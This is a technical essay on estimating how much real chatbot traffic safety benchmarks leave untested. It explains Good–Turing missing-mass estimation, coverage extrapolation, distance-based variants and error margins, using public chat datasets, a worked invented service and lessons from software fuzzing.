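An outside researcher can apply a matching rule to a public benchmark but needs a sampling frame, a collection of conversations from which to draw a sample for comparison. The best-known public frame for chatbot traffic is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used the original million conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, and found them a rough but useful guide to misbehavior rates at OpenAI. About two-thirds of the conversations in its sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, so an untested share measured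 on it is weak evidence about agents.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) combines five public collections into about 4.5 million conversations, 3.2 million of them from a later release of WildChat. Another million come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which recorded conversations with 25 models through a single demonstration website (*ShareChat*, 2025). People trying out chatbots on a demonstration site may well ask different things from people who use one every day.

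Collections of real conversations are large enough to study uncommon topics. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy in WildChat's 3.2 million conversations, or about one for every 217. Earlier studies of how well models answer such questions relied on expert-written material. A researcher could now check which of these real prompts have a counterpart in a safety benchmark.

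Some researchers ask users to donate their ChatGPT histories, which gives them more recent conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete histories from crowd workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and academics can apply for access to part of the data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people, but donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so occasional users are missing. Each donor also contributes many conversations, and a hundred conversations from one user provide less information about traffic than a hundred from different users, so the simple interval for a proportion would be too narrow.

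The largest recent studies publish totals instead of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* covers 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans, which software classified without any researcher reading them. The Rutgers panel covers 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, from people who chose to join. Outsiders can't apply their own matching rule to totals, so they have to use each study's categories. If a suite contained no health cases, the Rutgers figures would imply that at least 10.2% of the panel's conversations were untested, counting each conversation by its main subject. The figure is 22% with a separate Rutgers classifier that is applied to every conversation and counts emotional support as health.

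### Published measurements of coverage

Nobody appears to have published the share of real use that safety benchmarks cover. The closest figure, from Wan and colleagues, is for capability benchmarks, which test how well models do useful work. They sorted public queries into the 2,087 work activities listed by the US Department of Labor and built benchmarks for the 143 activities with at least 50 suitable queries. They compared those activities with Anthropic's statistics on how people use its Claude models. The benchmarks covered 12.5% of the activities in Anthropic's data but 31.3% of the usage, because they included many of the common activities.

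The share of Claude usage without a benchmark is 68.7% if usage with no identifiable activity is excluded, and 72.6% if all usage is counted. The result also depends on how finely the catalog divides work. Two of the most frequent activities, improving existing software and tutoring students, had no benchmark, although writing code and developing teaching materials did. A slightly looser matching rule would treat each pair as one activity and raise coverage considerably.

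Several studies of safety benchmarks report measures similar to coverage, but they don't compare the benchmarks with traffic. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) calculates an "uncovered rate" for tests of tool-using agents. It derives safety rules from a benchmark, applies them to computer-generated unsafe cases, and counts the cases that remain unsafe. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) gives the percentage of branches in a catalog of work that agent benchmarks touch, so a rare branch counts as much as a common one. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the make-up of 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks with national data on outpatient care, which describes patients' visits rather than their conversations with chatbots.

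Reviews of the field suggest that benchmark designers rarely make the comparison. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and reports that their results have not been validated against incidents in real deployments. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a checklist on which designers would state where their prompts come from and justify why the test scenarios represent real use, but they could complete both items without counting untested traffic.

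Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Wan and colleagues processed their 4.5 million conversations for less than $800 by using a cheap text search to pick out likely matches for a language model to examine. The search missed most of the activities for which the public data held enough queries, so it would greatly overstate an untested share. However, a sample of 10,000 conversations is small enough to search more thoroughly. Access is harder because developers hold both the recent logs and the unpublished test cases. A developer could run the count on its own servers and publish the percentage and the matching rule without releasing any conversations.

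## Estimating missing mass when test cases come from traffic

A developer who turns the sampled conversations into test cases can no longer use them for a direct count. A second random sample would solve this, but the developer would have to classify another 10,000 conversations. Good–Turing estimation needs only the first sample. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War while working on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

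The method estimates the missing mass, which is the share of traffic made up of kinds of conversations that don't appear in the sample. This is also the untested share if the developer tests the system only on the sampled conversations.

### Leaving out one conversation at a time

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the method as a series of trials, one for each conversation in the sample. Each trial removes one conversation from the full sample and treats it as the next to arrive. That conversation counts as new if no other conversation in the sample is of its kind. The estimate is the fraction of conversations that counted as new.

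Suppose a sample contains ten conversations of five kinds:

| Kind | Conversations | Does one of this kind remain after a removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 4 | Yes |
| Essay feedback | 2 | Yes |
| Translation | 2 | Yes |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 1 | No |
| Tax questions | 1 | No |

Two of the ten removals leave no other conversation of the same kind behind, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%.

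A removed conversation counts as new exactly when it is a singleton, so the developer only has to count singletons. If *f*₁ is the number of singletons and *n* is the sample size, then

missing mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

The invented service's sample of 10,000 conversations contains 300 singletons. The sample's estimated missing mass is therefore 300/10,000 = 3.0%, or about 1.5 million conversations a month, and its coverage is 97.0%. The existing suite of 8,000 cases leaves 12% of traffic untested. The random sample misses less traffic mainly because it draws each kind in proportion to how often people use it.

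The estimate is slightly too high on average, because each trial uses a sample of *n* − 1 conversations, and a smaller sample misses a little more. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) gives an exact formula for the average excess. The excess is never more than 1/*n*, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

Berend and Kontorovich also give a limit on the expected missing mass that a developer can calculate before looking at the data. If there are *K* kinds and the sample size *n* is larger than *K*, the expected missing mass is at most *K*/(2.718 × *n*), however common or rare each kind is. With 2,000 kinds and 10,000 conversations, this limit is 7.4%. At the finest level of detail, there are 40,000 kinds, which is more than the number of sampled conversations, so a different formula applies and the limit is 78%. A sample of 10,000 conversations may therefore be far too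 small for such a detailed rule.

The estimate depends entirely on the singletons, so sorting errors can change it considerably. If the software wrongly gave 100 of the 10,000 conversations a kind of their own, the number of singletons would rise to about 400 and the estimate to 4.0%. Spangher and colleagues use *f*₁/*n* to track how many new prompt units they are still finding. They group those units by syntax, which keeps paraphrases separate and inflates *f*₁, so they treat their results as upper bounds.

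A catch-all category lowers the estimate instead. Suppose 100 of the 300 singletons fit no listed kind and the software puts them all under "other". They then count as one common kind, and the estimate falls to 2.0%. The developer has to sort these conversations into kinds of their own before counting.

### Adding the sample to the existing suite

The invented developer already has 8,000 cases and wants to know how much traffic will remain untested after the sampled conversations join them. A new conversation will then be untested only if its kind is missing from both the sample and the old suite. In the leave-one-out trials, a removed conversation counts as untested if its kind appears neither among the other 9,999 conversations nor among the 8,000 cases. These are the singletons that match no suite case. There are 240 of them, so

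untested share of the combined suite ≈ 240/10,000 = 2.4%.

The remaining 60 singletons belong to kinds that the suite already covered, so adding the sample reduces the untested share from 12% to about 2.4%. If the 1,200 conversations that matched nothing belong to 400 kinds, the developer needs only 400 new cases under the matching rule, one for each kind, rather than 10,000.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average squared error of this kind of restricted count shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n* for any region of the input space fixed in advance. In the invented service, the region is all kinds without a suite case, and the developer fixed it by finishing the suite before drawing the sample.

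The estimate can fail if the developer uses the same sample to choose which kinds of traffic the suite covers. Suppose the developer writes suite cases for the 240 uncovered singletons and then repeats the count on the same sample. Every singleton now matches a suite case, so the new estimate is zero. But the kinds that appeared in neither the sample nor the original suite still account for about 2.4% of traffic. The developer should count singletons against the suite as it was before the sample was drawn, and report the resulting 2.4% for the combined suite.

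Feldman and colleagues show that the error stays small even when the developer uses the sample to choose the region, as long as the choice reveals little about the sample or the developer can choose only from a sufficiently simple family of regions. For example, the developer might prepare ten sets of extra cases in advance and use the sample to decide which set to add. A choice among ten sets can reveal only a limited amount about the sample, and it raises Feldman and colleagues' bound on the squared error to at most about 3.3 times its value for a fixed region.

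The developer can also restrict the count to possibly dangerous traffic. Suppose a filter that the developer fixed in advance marks 12 of the 240 uncovered singletons as possibly dangerous. The estimated share of traffic that is untested and marked by the filter is 12/10,000 = 0.12%, or about 60,000 conversations a month. A safety team may find this estimate more useful than the overall 2.4%.

Feldman and colleagues' main application is a classifier with memorized corrections. For example, a developer might train a classifier on 10,000 examples and store the right answer for each of the 50 it still gets wrong. The patched classifier makes no mistakes on its training data, but this doesn't show how well it will perform on new data. If 20 of the 50 corrected examples occurred only once in the data, the restricted count gives an estimated error rate of 20/10,000 = 0.2%. Because the training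 data determined which examples the classifier got wrong, this estimate is reliable only under the conditions for regions chosen from the sample.

### Kinds with only a few conversations

One example may not be enough to test a kind, since a single pass can be due to chance. The leave-one-out trials can also estimate how much traffic belongs to kinds that the sample contains only a few times. When a conversation is one of *j* + 1 of its kind, removing it leaves *j* others. If *f*ⱼ₊₁ is the number of kinds that appear *j* + 1 times, there are (*j* + 1) × *f*ⱼ₊₁ such conversations. Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, uses this argument to obtain the general rule:

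traffic share of kinds seen *j* times ≈ (*j* + 1) × *f*ⱼ₊₁/*n*.

Setting *j* to zero gives *f*₁/*n* again. In the invented service, 110 kinds appear exactly twice, so the 300 kinds that appear once account for about 2 × 110/10,000 = 2.2% of traffic. Their share of the sample is higher, at 3.0%, because a rare kind that happens to appear looks more common than it is. Kinds that never appear account for about another 300/10,000 = 3.0% of traffic, so kinds seen fewer than twice account for about 5.2% in total.

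The rule works badly for common kinds. In the ten-conversation sample, recipes appear four times and no kind appears five times, so the rule gives recipes a traffic share of 5 × 0/10 = 0, even though they are the most common kind. *Besting Good--Turing* (2025) notes that the method helps most with rare items. For kinds with many examples, the developer can use their observed share of the sample.

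Pal and colleagues generalize the missing mass to any minimum number of examples. For a threshold τ, their blind-spot mass is

sum of *p*(*k*) over all kinds *k* that appear fewer than τ times in the sample.

With τ = 1 this is the missing mass. With τ = 2, the Good–Turing estimate for the invented service is the 5.2% above.

Pal and colleagues found that finer states raised the blind-spot mass in an experiment with 1,533 short recordings from two people wearing motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 states, adding the tilt of the chest sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. They defined even finer states for a separate set of wearable recordings and reported a blind-spot mass of 94.9% for τ = 5. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions, which they sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code.

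Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that poorly covered states are a general feature of deployed machine learning. This is weak evidence because both figures depend on how finely they divided the data. Sorting 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis will leave most diagnoses with only a few patients. When they sorted the separate wearable recordings by activity alone, each of the five activities in their worked example had more than 100 recordings.

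Pal and colleagues also calculated all of their reported figures from observed frequencies rather than Good–Turing estimates, although they present blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method. A state with three of 1,000 recordings gets a probability of 0.3%, and a state with none gets zero. With τ = 1, this calculation gives a blind-spot mass of zero for any dataset. For the invented service with τ = 2, it gives 3.0% instead of 5.2%.

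Using observed frequencies with a threshold of τ gives the same number as using Good–Turing with a threshold of τ − 1. Both 94.9% figures are therefore what Good–Turing would give for states with fewer than four examples. Its estimates for states with fewer than five would be the same or higher.

### How much more sampling would help

Ecologists face the same problem when they want to know how much of an animal community belongs to species they haven't yet caught. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, improve the estimate by also using *f*₂, the number of species seen exactly twice. In terms of conversations, their formula is

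sample coverage ≈ 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × *A*, where *A* = (*n* − 1)*f*₁/((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂).

The factor *A* corrects for the conversation that each leave-one-out trial removes. For the ten-conversation sample, *A* is 18/22, which lowers the estimated missing mass from 20% to 16.4%. For the invented service, *A* is 0.99993, which lowers the estimate by only about 0.0002 percentage points, so sample coverage remains 97.0%.

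Chao and Jost extrapolate by applying the same factor once for every additional conversation:

missing mass after *m* more conversations ≈ (*f*₁/*n*) × *A*^(*m* + 1).

| Additional conversations | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 5,000 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 15,000 | 1.0% |

By this formula, the invented developer needs about 15,000 more conversations to reduce the missing mass to 1%. However, in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) consider the extrapolation reliable only when the additional sample is smaller than the original. The developer can therefore trust the formula up to about 10,000 more conversations, where it gives a missing mass of 1.4%. It would be better to collect those first and then recalculate from the larger sample.

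The formula assumes that each additional conversation reduces the missing mass by the same percentage, as it would on average if all the unseen kinds were equally common. But more common kinds tend to turn up first, which slows the decline, so 15,000 is probably too low. Berend and Kontorovich's limit is more cautious. With 2,000 kinds, a total sample of about 74,000 conversations keeps the expected missing mass at or below 1%, however common each kind is.

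A developer without a fixed target can instead ask whether the next batch of conversations is worth classifying. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each additional draw lowers the missing mass by about 2*f*₂/*n*². Its method uses this estimate to decide how many answers to request from a language model, stopping when another answer would make too little difference. In the invented service, the next 1,000 conversations would lower the missing mass by about 0.2 percentage points. The developer can stop if that reduction isn't worth the effort of classifying them.

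Sample size is a poor guide to coverage. Chao and Jost compare insects and birds from several sites. For samples of 200 animals, they estimate coverage of 63% for beetles in old-growth forest, 84% for beetles in second-growth forest, 93% for woodland birds and 96% for heathland birds. The old-growth sample has 237 beetles of 112 species, 84 of which appear only once. A chat assistant with very varied use would likewise need a much larger sample than a shop's chatbot to reach the same coverage.

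### Counting the unseen kinds

The missing mass is a share of traffic, but a developer who has to write a test case for each new kind may also want to know how many kinds to expect. In 1956, Good and Toulmin published a way to predict this. If the additional sample is *t* times as large as the original one, then

number of new kinds ≈ *f*₁*t* − *f*₂*t*² + *f*₃*t*³ − …

For another 1,000 conversations, *t* is 0.1. The first term is 30, because each conversation has about a 3% chance of being of a new kind. The second term subtracts 1.1, mainly because some of these new kinds will appear more than once. The later terms are tiny, so the developer can expect about 29 new kinds. A similar series puts the missing mass after the addition at about 2.8%.

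The series becomes unstable when the additional sample is larger than the original. For 15,000 more conversations, *t* is 1.5, and the formula multiplies the number of kinds seen 20 times by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. One kind more or fewer in that group would change the prediction by about 3,300, although the developer's whole list contains only 2,000 kinds.

Chao's richness estimator, often called Chao1, estimates how many kinds exist in total, including those that would appear only in a much larger sample. In large samples, it puts the number of unseen kinds at about

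*f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 300²/(2 × 110) ≈ 409.

Chao and colleagues describe this as a lower bound. If the sample contains 1,500 of the 2,000 kinds on the developer's list, 500 kinds are absent, which is consistent with the bound. A developer with a complete list can get this number by subtraction, so the estimator is most useful when the kinds come from clustering and nobody knows how many there are.

The number of unseen kinds is much harder to estimate than their share of traffic. Chao and colleagues note that even a tiny percentage of missing coverage could contain an infinite number of rare species. In the invented service, the 3.0% of traffic that is unseen could contain 500 kinds or 50,000, and a sample of 10,000 might look much the same in both cases. Sample coverage of 97% therefore does not mean that developers have found 97% of the kinds.

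*A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* illustrates the difference with an imaginary community. Three species account for 50%, 30% and 15% of the animals, and 100 others account for 0.05% each. An ecologist who catches one animal of each common species has found three of 103 species, but those three make up 95% of the community. The example also shows why Good–Turing needs a reasonably large sample. Each species in the sample was caught only once, so the estimated missing mass is 100%, when the true figure is 5%.

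### Using distances instead of kinds

The methods so far require separate kinds, which a matching rule based on a distance *r* does not provide. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, extends the missing mass to this case. It becomes the probability that a new conversation is more than *r* away from every conversation in the sample. The leave-one-out trials work as before, and a removed conversation counts as new if none of the others is within *r* of it. Therefore

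missing mass at distance *r* ≈ share of sampled conversations with no neighbor within *r*.

For example, suppose four sampled conversations lie on a line at 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 5, and *r* is 1. Only the last has no neighbor within *r*, so the estimate is 1/4. To include an existing suite, the developer counts only the conversations that have neither another sampled conversation nor a suite case within *r*.

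Maurer shows that the average excess is again at most 1/*n*, and that the estimate differs from the true missing mass by at most

1/*n* + √(3/(*n*δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is 7.8 percentage points. If 500 of the invented service's conversations had no neighbor, the estimate would be 5.0%, but this formula would guarantee only that the missing mass is below 12.8%. The margin also grows quickly when the developer wants more confidence. For separate kinds, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee whose margin grows much more slowly.

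A developer who mainly wants to avoid understating the missing mass can use Maurer's one-sided bound. It keeps the conversations in the random order in which the developer drew them. For each of the last *m*, the developer checks whether any earlier conversation lies within *r*. Let *T* be the share that have no earlier neighbor. Each of these checks is a fair test of the conversations before it. Since adding conversations can only reduce the missing mass, *T* tends to be too high for the full sample, which is the safer direction for an upper bound. With 95% confidence,

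missing mass ≤ *T* + √(2 ln(20)/*m*).

Suppose *m* is 5,000 and 300 of those conversations have no earlier neighbor. Then *T* is 6.0%, the added margin is 3.5 points, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Maurer gives another version that doubles *T* but adds a much smaller margin, about 0.17 points in this example. This version is tighter when *T* is small. If *T* were 1%, the first version would give 4.5% and the second about 2.2%.

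Distances also create a problem that separate kinds don't have, because one conversation can be close to many others that are far from one another. Maurer constructs an extreme case in a space with very many dimensions, where nearly all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and a few lie at its center. Two random points on the surface are almost always about 1.41 apart, so they don't count as neighbors if *r* is 1.2, but the center is a neighbor of every point on the surface.

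If the sample contains no input from the center, almost every new input is far from everything in the sample, so the missing mass is nearly 100%. If the sample contains even one input from the center, the missing mass is zero. With a sample of 10,000, the two outcomes are equally likely when about one input in 14,400 lies at the center. The estimate is accurate for the developer's own sample either way, because the share of points without a neighbor also drops from nearly 100% to zero. But two developers who sampled the same traffic could get opposite results. Maurer proves that, for this reason, no method can reliably estimate the average missing mass over repeated samples for every possible distribution.

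Something similar could happen with a vague request such as "Can you help me with something?" if its embedding lay within *r* of many unrelated conversations. One copy in the sample would make all of them count as tested. The developer can check for this by finding the conversations with the most neighbors and recalculating the estimate with each one removed in turn. If removing any one raises the estimate by several points, the distance rule is probably too loose.

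Maurer measures the risk by the largest number of sampled points that are all more than *r* apart but fit inside a single ball of radius *r*. The smaller this number is, the less the estimate varies from one sample to the next. It is always 1 for separate kinds, at most 2 on a line and at most 5 in a plane, but it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, though real data often vary in far fewer ways. Maurer knows of no efficient way to calculate the number when it is large, but a developer can check whether it exceeds a small limit.

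The rule for kinds seen *j* times also has a version based on distance. Yi estimates the probability that a new input will be close to some value that occurs exactly *j* times in the sample, even when the neighborhoods of different values overlap. The worst-case average squared error is of the same order as for separate kinds. With a sample of 10,000, the guarantee is still loose, allowing a typical error of up to about 4.9 percentage points for values that occur once.

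## Checking the estimate and its error

The estimated missing mass of 3.0% comes from one random sample, and another sample of 10,000 conversations would give a slightly different number. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh work out how far the Good–Turing estimate typically lies from the true missing mass. For large samples,

average squared error ≈ (1/*n*) × [2*f*₂/*n* + (*f*₁/*n*)(1 − *f*₁/*n*)],

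where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds that appear once and twice. The invented service has 300 and 110 of these, so the square root of the average squared error is 0.226 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an approximate 95% interval of 3.0% ± 0.44 points, or between 1.3 and 1.7 million conversations a month.

Without the *f*₂ term, this would be the ordinary formula for a proportion, and the margin would be 0.33 points. The extra term is needed because the missing mass is itself random. Two samples of the same traffic miss different kinds, so the quantity the developer is estimating changes from sample to sample.

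The formula also works for the combined suite if the developer counts only kinds that match no case in the old suite. Of the kinds seen once, 240 meet this condition. If 90 of the 110 kinds seen twice also meet it, the combined suite leaves an estimated 2.4% of traffic untested, ± 0.40 points.

### Why a guaranteed margin is so much wider

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for every distribution and every sample size. With probability at least 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate differs from the missing mass by at most

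1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*n*).

For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, this is 5.1 points. The guarantee therefore allows a missing mass of anything from zero to 8.1%.

| Basis for the margin | Margin around 3.0% |
|---|---|
| Large-sample formula with the observed *f*₁ and *f*₂ | 0.44 points |
| Large-sample formula for the worst possible distribution | 1.5 points |
| Guarantee for every distribution and sample size | 5.1 points |

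Part of the difference comes from data that the guarantee ignores. A sample with 300 singletons is good evidence that the traffic is not the hardest type to estimate. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, for large samples, the average squared error is at most about 0.618/*n* for any distribution, which gives the middle row of the table. With a sample of 10,000 conversations, the error comes close to this limit if the traffic consists of about 11,700 equally common kinds, and the sample would then miss about 43% of the traffic.

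The rest of the difference comes from the method of proof. The proof allows 2.1 points for the missing mass to stray from its average and 3.0 points for the estimate to stray from its own, then adds the two, as if they would always stray in opposite directions. It also uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity can stray based on the most that any one observation could change it. Replacing one conversation can change the number of singletons by at most two, and the proof allows for a change of that size at every conversation. But most conversations belong to common kinds, and swapping one of these for another doesn't change the number of singletons.

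The 0.44-point margin therefore describes the likely error better, provided that the sample is large and contains many singletons. With a small sample, an estimate may be accurate only by luck. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to the same question. Good–Turing estimates a missing mass of 20%, and the true value is 21%. But the large-sample formula, although only a rough guide for 15 answers, puts the typical error at 17 points.

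Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate toward 50%, and moves it further when singletons account for more of the observed probability. With their settings, it would raise the invented service's estimate from 3.0% to between 3.1% and 3.3%. In their tests on simulated distributions, the corrected estimates of missing mass were about as good overall as plain Good–Turing estimates.

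### Very small missing masses

A margin of error can be small in percentage points but large compared with the estimate. The invented developer found 12 singletons that matched no suite case and that a filter marked as possibly dangerous. If four kinds seen twice also meet both conditions, the estimate is 0.12% ± 0.09 points, or between 16,000 and 104,000 conversations a month. This range is approximate because there are so few singletons.

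A safety team might reasonably want an estimate within, say, 10% of the true value, however small that value is. The guarantees described so far, including the one by Feldman and colleagues, don't provide this because they limit the error in percentage points. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can achieve every desired level of relative accuracy for every distribution, even with unlimited data. For any estimator, there is some distribution on which its relative error keeps exceeding a fixed amount, with at least a fixed probability, as the sample grows.

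Mossel and Ohannessian's proof starts with traffic in which each kind is half as common as the one before. It then splits the rarer kinds into pairs, giving one member of each pair a quarter of the probability and the other three quarters. Suppose the sample contains one member of a pair and nothing rarer. The missing member could be the more common one or the rarer one, and the missing mass is 1.4 times as large in one case as in the other. An estimator gives the same answer for the same sample, so it must be wrong in at least one case. The fixed amount in the proof is only 0.01%, though they didn't seriously try to improve it. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't imply that estimates are usually bad.

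The problem is easier to see when the sample has no singletons. Two services might each have a few very common kinds of conversation and thousands of extremely rare ones, with the rare kinds making up 0.01% of traffic in the first service and 0.0001% in the second. A sample of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kinds in the first service and a 99% chance in the second. When that happens, Good–Turing estimates the missing mass as zero for either service, although at 50 million conversations a month it amounts to 5,000 conversations in the first and 50 in the second.

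So the missing mass can be above zero even when there are no singletons. The large-sample formula doesn't help, because it gives a margin of zero if no kinds were seen twice either. The developer can draw a fresh random sample and look for kinds that were absent from the first one. If 10,000 new conversations contain none, the rule of three puts the missing mass below 0.03%, or 15,000 conversations a month, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million new conversations.

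Mossel and Ohannessian cite earlier work showing that Good–Turing does achieve relative accuracy for heavy-tailed distributions, in which probabilities fall so slowly from common kinds to rare ones that singletons keep turning up however large the sample grows. Chat traffic may be heavy-tailed if the kinds are very detailed. But the invented developer has a fixed list of 2,000 kinds, and a large enough sample would contain each of them several times. As the missing mass approached zero, the developer would have fewer and fewer singletons to estimate it from.

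### Estimators with smaller errors

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, investigate whether another formula can do better than Good–Turing. They show that, on average, the missing mass equals a series whose first term is the Good–Turing estimate:

*f*₁/*n* − 2*f*₂/(*n*(*n* − 1)) + …

The remaining terms correct Good–Turing's slight upward bias, which is negligible for the invented service. Including them barely changes the average squared error, because nearly all of that error comes from chance variation between samples.

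To reduce the chance variation, Lee and Böhme search among the many formulas for the same average, each of which gives an estimator with a different variance. Some of these formulas use counts from only part of the sample. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best ones, looks for the formula with the lowest estimated squared error. Estimating that error requires a guess at the true distribution, which Lee and Böhme construct from the Good–Turing estimate and Chao's estimate of the number of unseen kinds.

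The resulting estimators' average squared error was roughly 80% of Good–Turing's. They did better in about 93% of runs when the sample was at least as large as the number of kinds. But these tests used 100 kinds and at most 200 observations, and the advantage shrank as samples grew. On data about characters in Shakespeare's plays, the squared error was 29% lower with 100 observations but only 2% lower with 500.

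Even the full 20% reduction would narrow the invented service's margin from 0.44 to 0.40 points. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with 10,000 conversations, every estimator has a typical error of at least about 0.5 points for the least favorable traffic. Good–Turing's typical error is at most about 0.79 points. The developer has more to gain from checking whether the conversations are independent draws.

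### Users who repeat themselves

Good–Turing estimation assumes that each conversation is a separate draw from traffic. A uniform random sample of a month's log satisfies this assumption for that month, even if some users appear in the log hundreds of times. The assumption fails if the developer picks users at random and takes all of their conversations, as researchers do when they collect donated chat histories.

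Suppose every user of a service has four conversations a month, all of the same kind. A developer picks 2,500 users at random and collects their 10,000 conversations from one month. Each kind in the sample appears at least four times, so there are no singletons and the estimated missing mass is zero. The estimate would be zero even if every sampled user had a different kind of conversation and most other users had kinds that the sample lacked.

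Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyze the same problem in sequences. In their example, each item usually repeats the one before it and is otherwise drawn at random from a huge number of equally common items. With a million items and a 10% chance of a fresh draw at each step, 10,000 steps will include about 1,000 different items. The missing mass is then about 99.9%, but the Good–Turing estimate averages about 1%, because an item is a singleton only if the sequence moves on immediately. A longer sequence doesn't fix this if the number of possible items is still much larger than the number of steps.

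In each leave-one-out trial, their solution removes an item together with a window of its neighbors, then checks whether the item appears among the remaining items. The window has to be long enough that the items outside it are nearly independent of the item being tested.

For chat traffic, the natural window is everything from the same user. The developer leaves out one user at a time, which gives

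missing mass for a new user's conversations ≈ share of sampled conversations whose kind no other sampled user sent.

If 500 of the 2,500 users each have a kind of conversation that nobody else in the sample has, their 2,000 conversations count as new, and the estimate rises from zero to 20%. The margin of error should also be based on 2,500 independent users instead of 10,000 independent conversations. If another 200 kinds each have exactly two users, the large-sample formula gives a margin of 2.2 percentage points.

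This repair makes little difference to the invented service's sample, which contains only one in 5,000 of the month's conversations. Someone with 20 conversations a month will rarely appear in it twice. But an automated account with 50,000 conversations would appear about ten times and could hide a kind of conversation that only it has. The developer should therefore keep an anonymous user label with each sampled conversation.

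### What software testers learned

Software testers have used these estimators for years to decide when to stop testing. A fuzzer is a program that tests other software on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and security flaws. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its species is a behavior of the software that a monitoring tool can recognize, such as the input's path through the code. Testers call the missing mass the discovery probability because it is the chance that the next input belongs to a new species.

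In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme uses the discovery probability as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, given that no input has done so yet. Inputs that expose an error count as separate species from inputs that take the same path harmlessly, so the first input to expose an error must belong to a new species.

The argument depends on checking what the software does with every input. In the hypothetical service, a request's kind depends only on its input, so an unsafe response to a familiar request doesn't count as a new kind. The 3.0% figure is therefore not an upper bound on the failure rate.

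Böhme's bound applies only to errors the monitoring tool can recognize and inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails when the battery is low, a flaw that a fuzzer unable to simulate a low battery will never find, however small the estimated discovery probability becomes. The bound also applies only to the fuzzer's own mix of inputs, which may differ greatly from what users send.

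A single test can also belong to many species, since it runs many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program with four singletons after 99 tests. The hundredth test enters a long, unexplored section of code and raises the number to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate is then 1,021 divided by 100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead use a method by Ma and Chao that counts the tests containing at least one singleton. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was one fifth of Good–Turing's.

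The same correction applies to conversations if a developer labels every request in them, since one long conversation about an obscure hobby might contain 20 singletons. The problem doesn't arise in the invented service because each conversation has a single kind.

### Search changes what is new

Many modern fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which observe which code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reach new code. This makes them better at finding bugs, but it also changes the probability of each type of input during the test. Testers call the resulting error in the estimate adaptive bias.

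In *STADS*, Böhme tested the estimators on AFL, a greybox fuzzer, using six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The bias was reasonably low and decreased as AFL generated more inputs. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn from earlier inputs substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing, because a greybox fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error goes up as it learns. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls below an acceptable limit might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reaches that limit. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that this effect, called adaptive bias, also prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program's code a fuzzer can ever reach.

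These findings are compatible with Lee and Böhme's finding that Good–Turing overestimates the risk, because the errors have different causes. Counting many pieces of code from one test makes the estimate too high, while a search that improves over time can make it too low.

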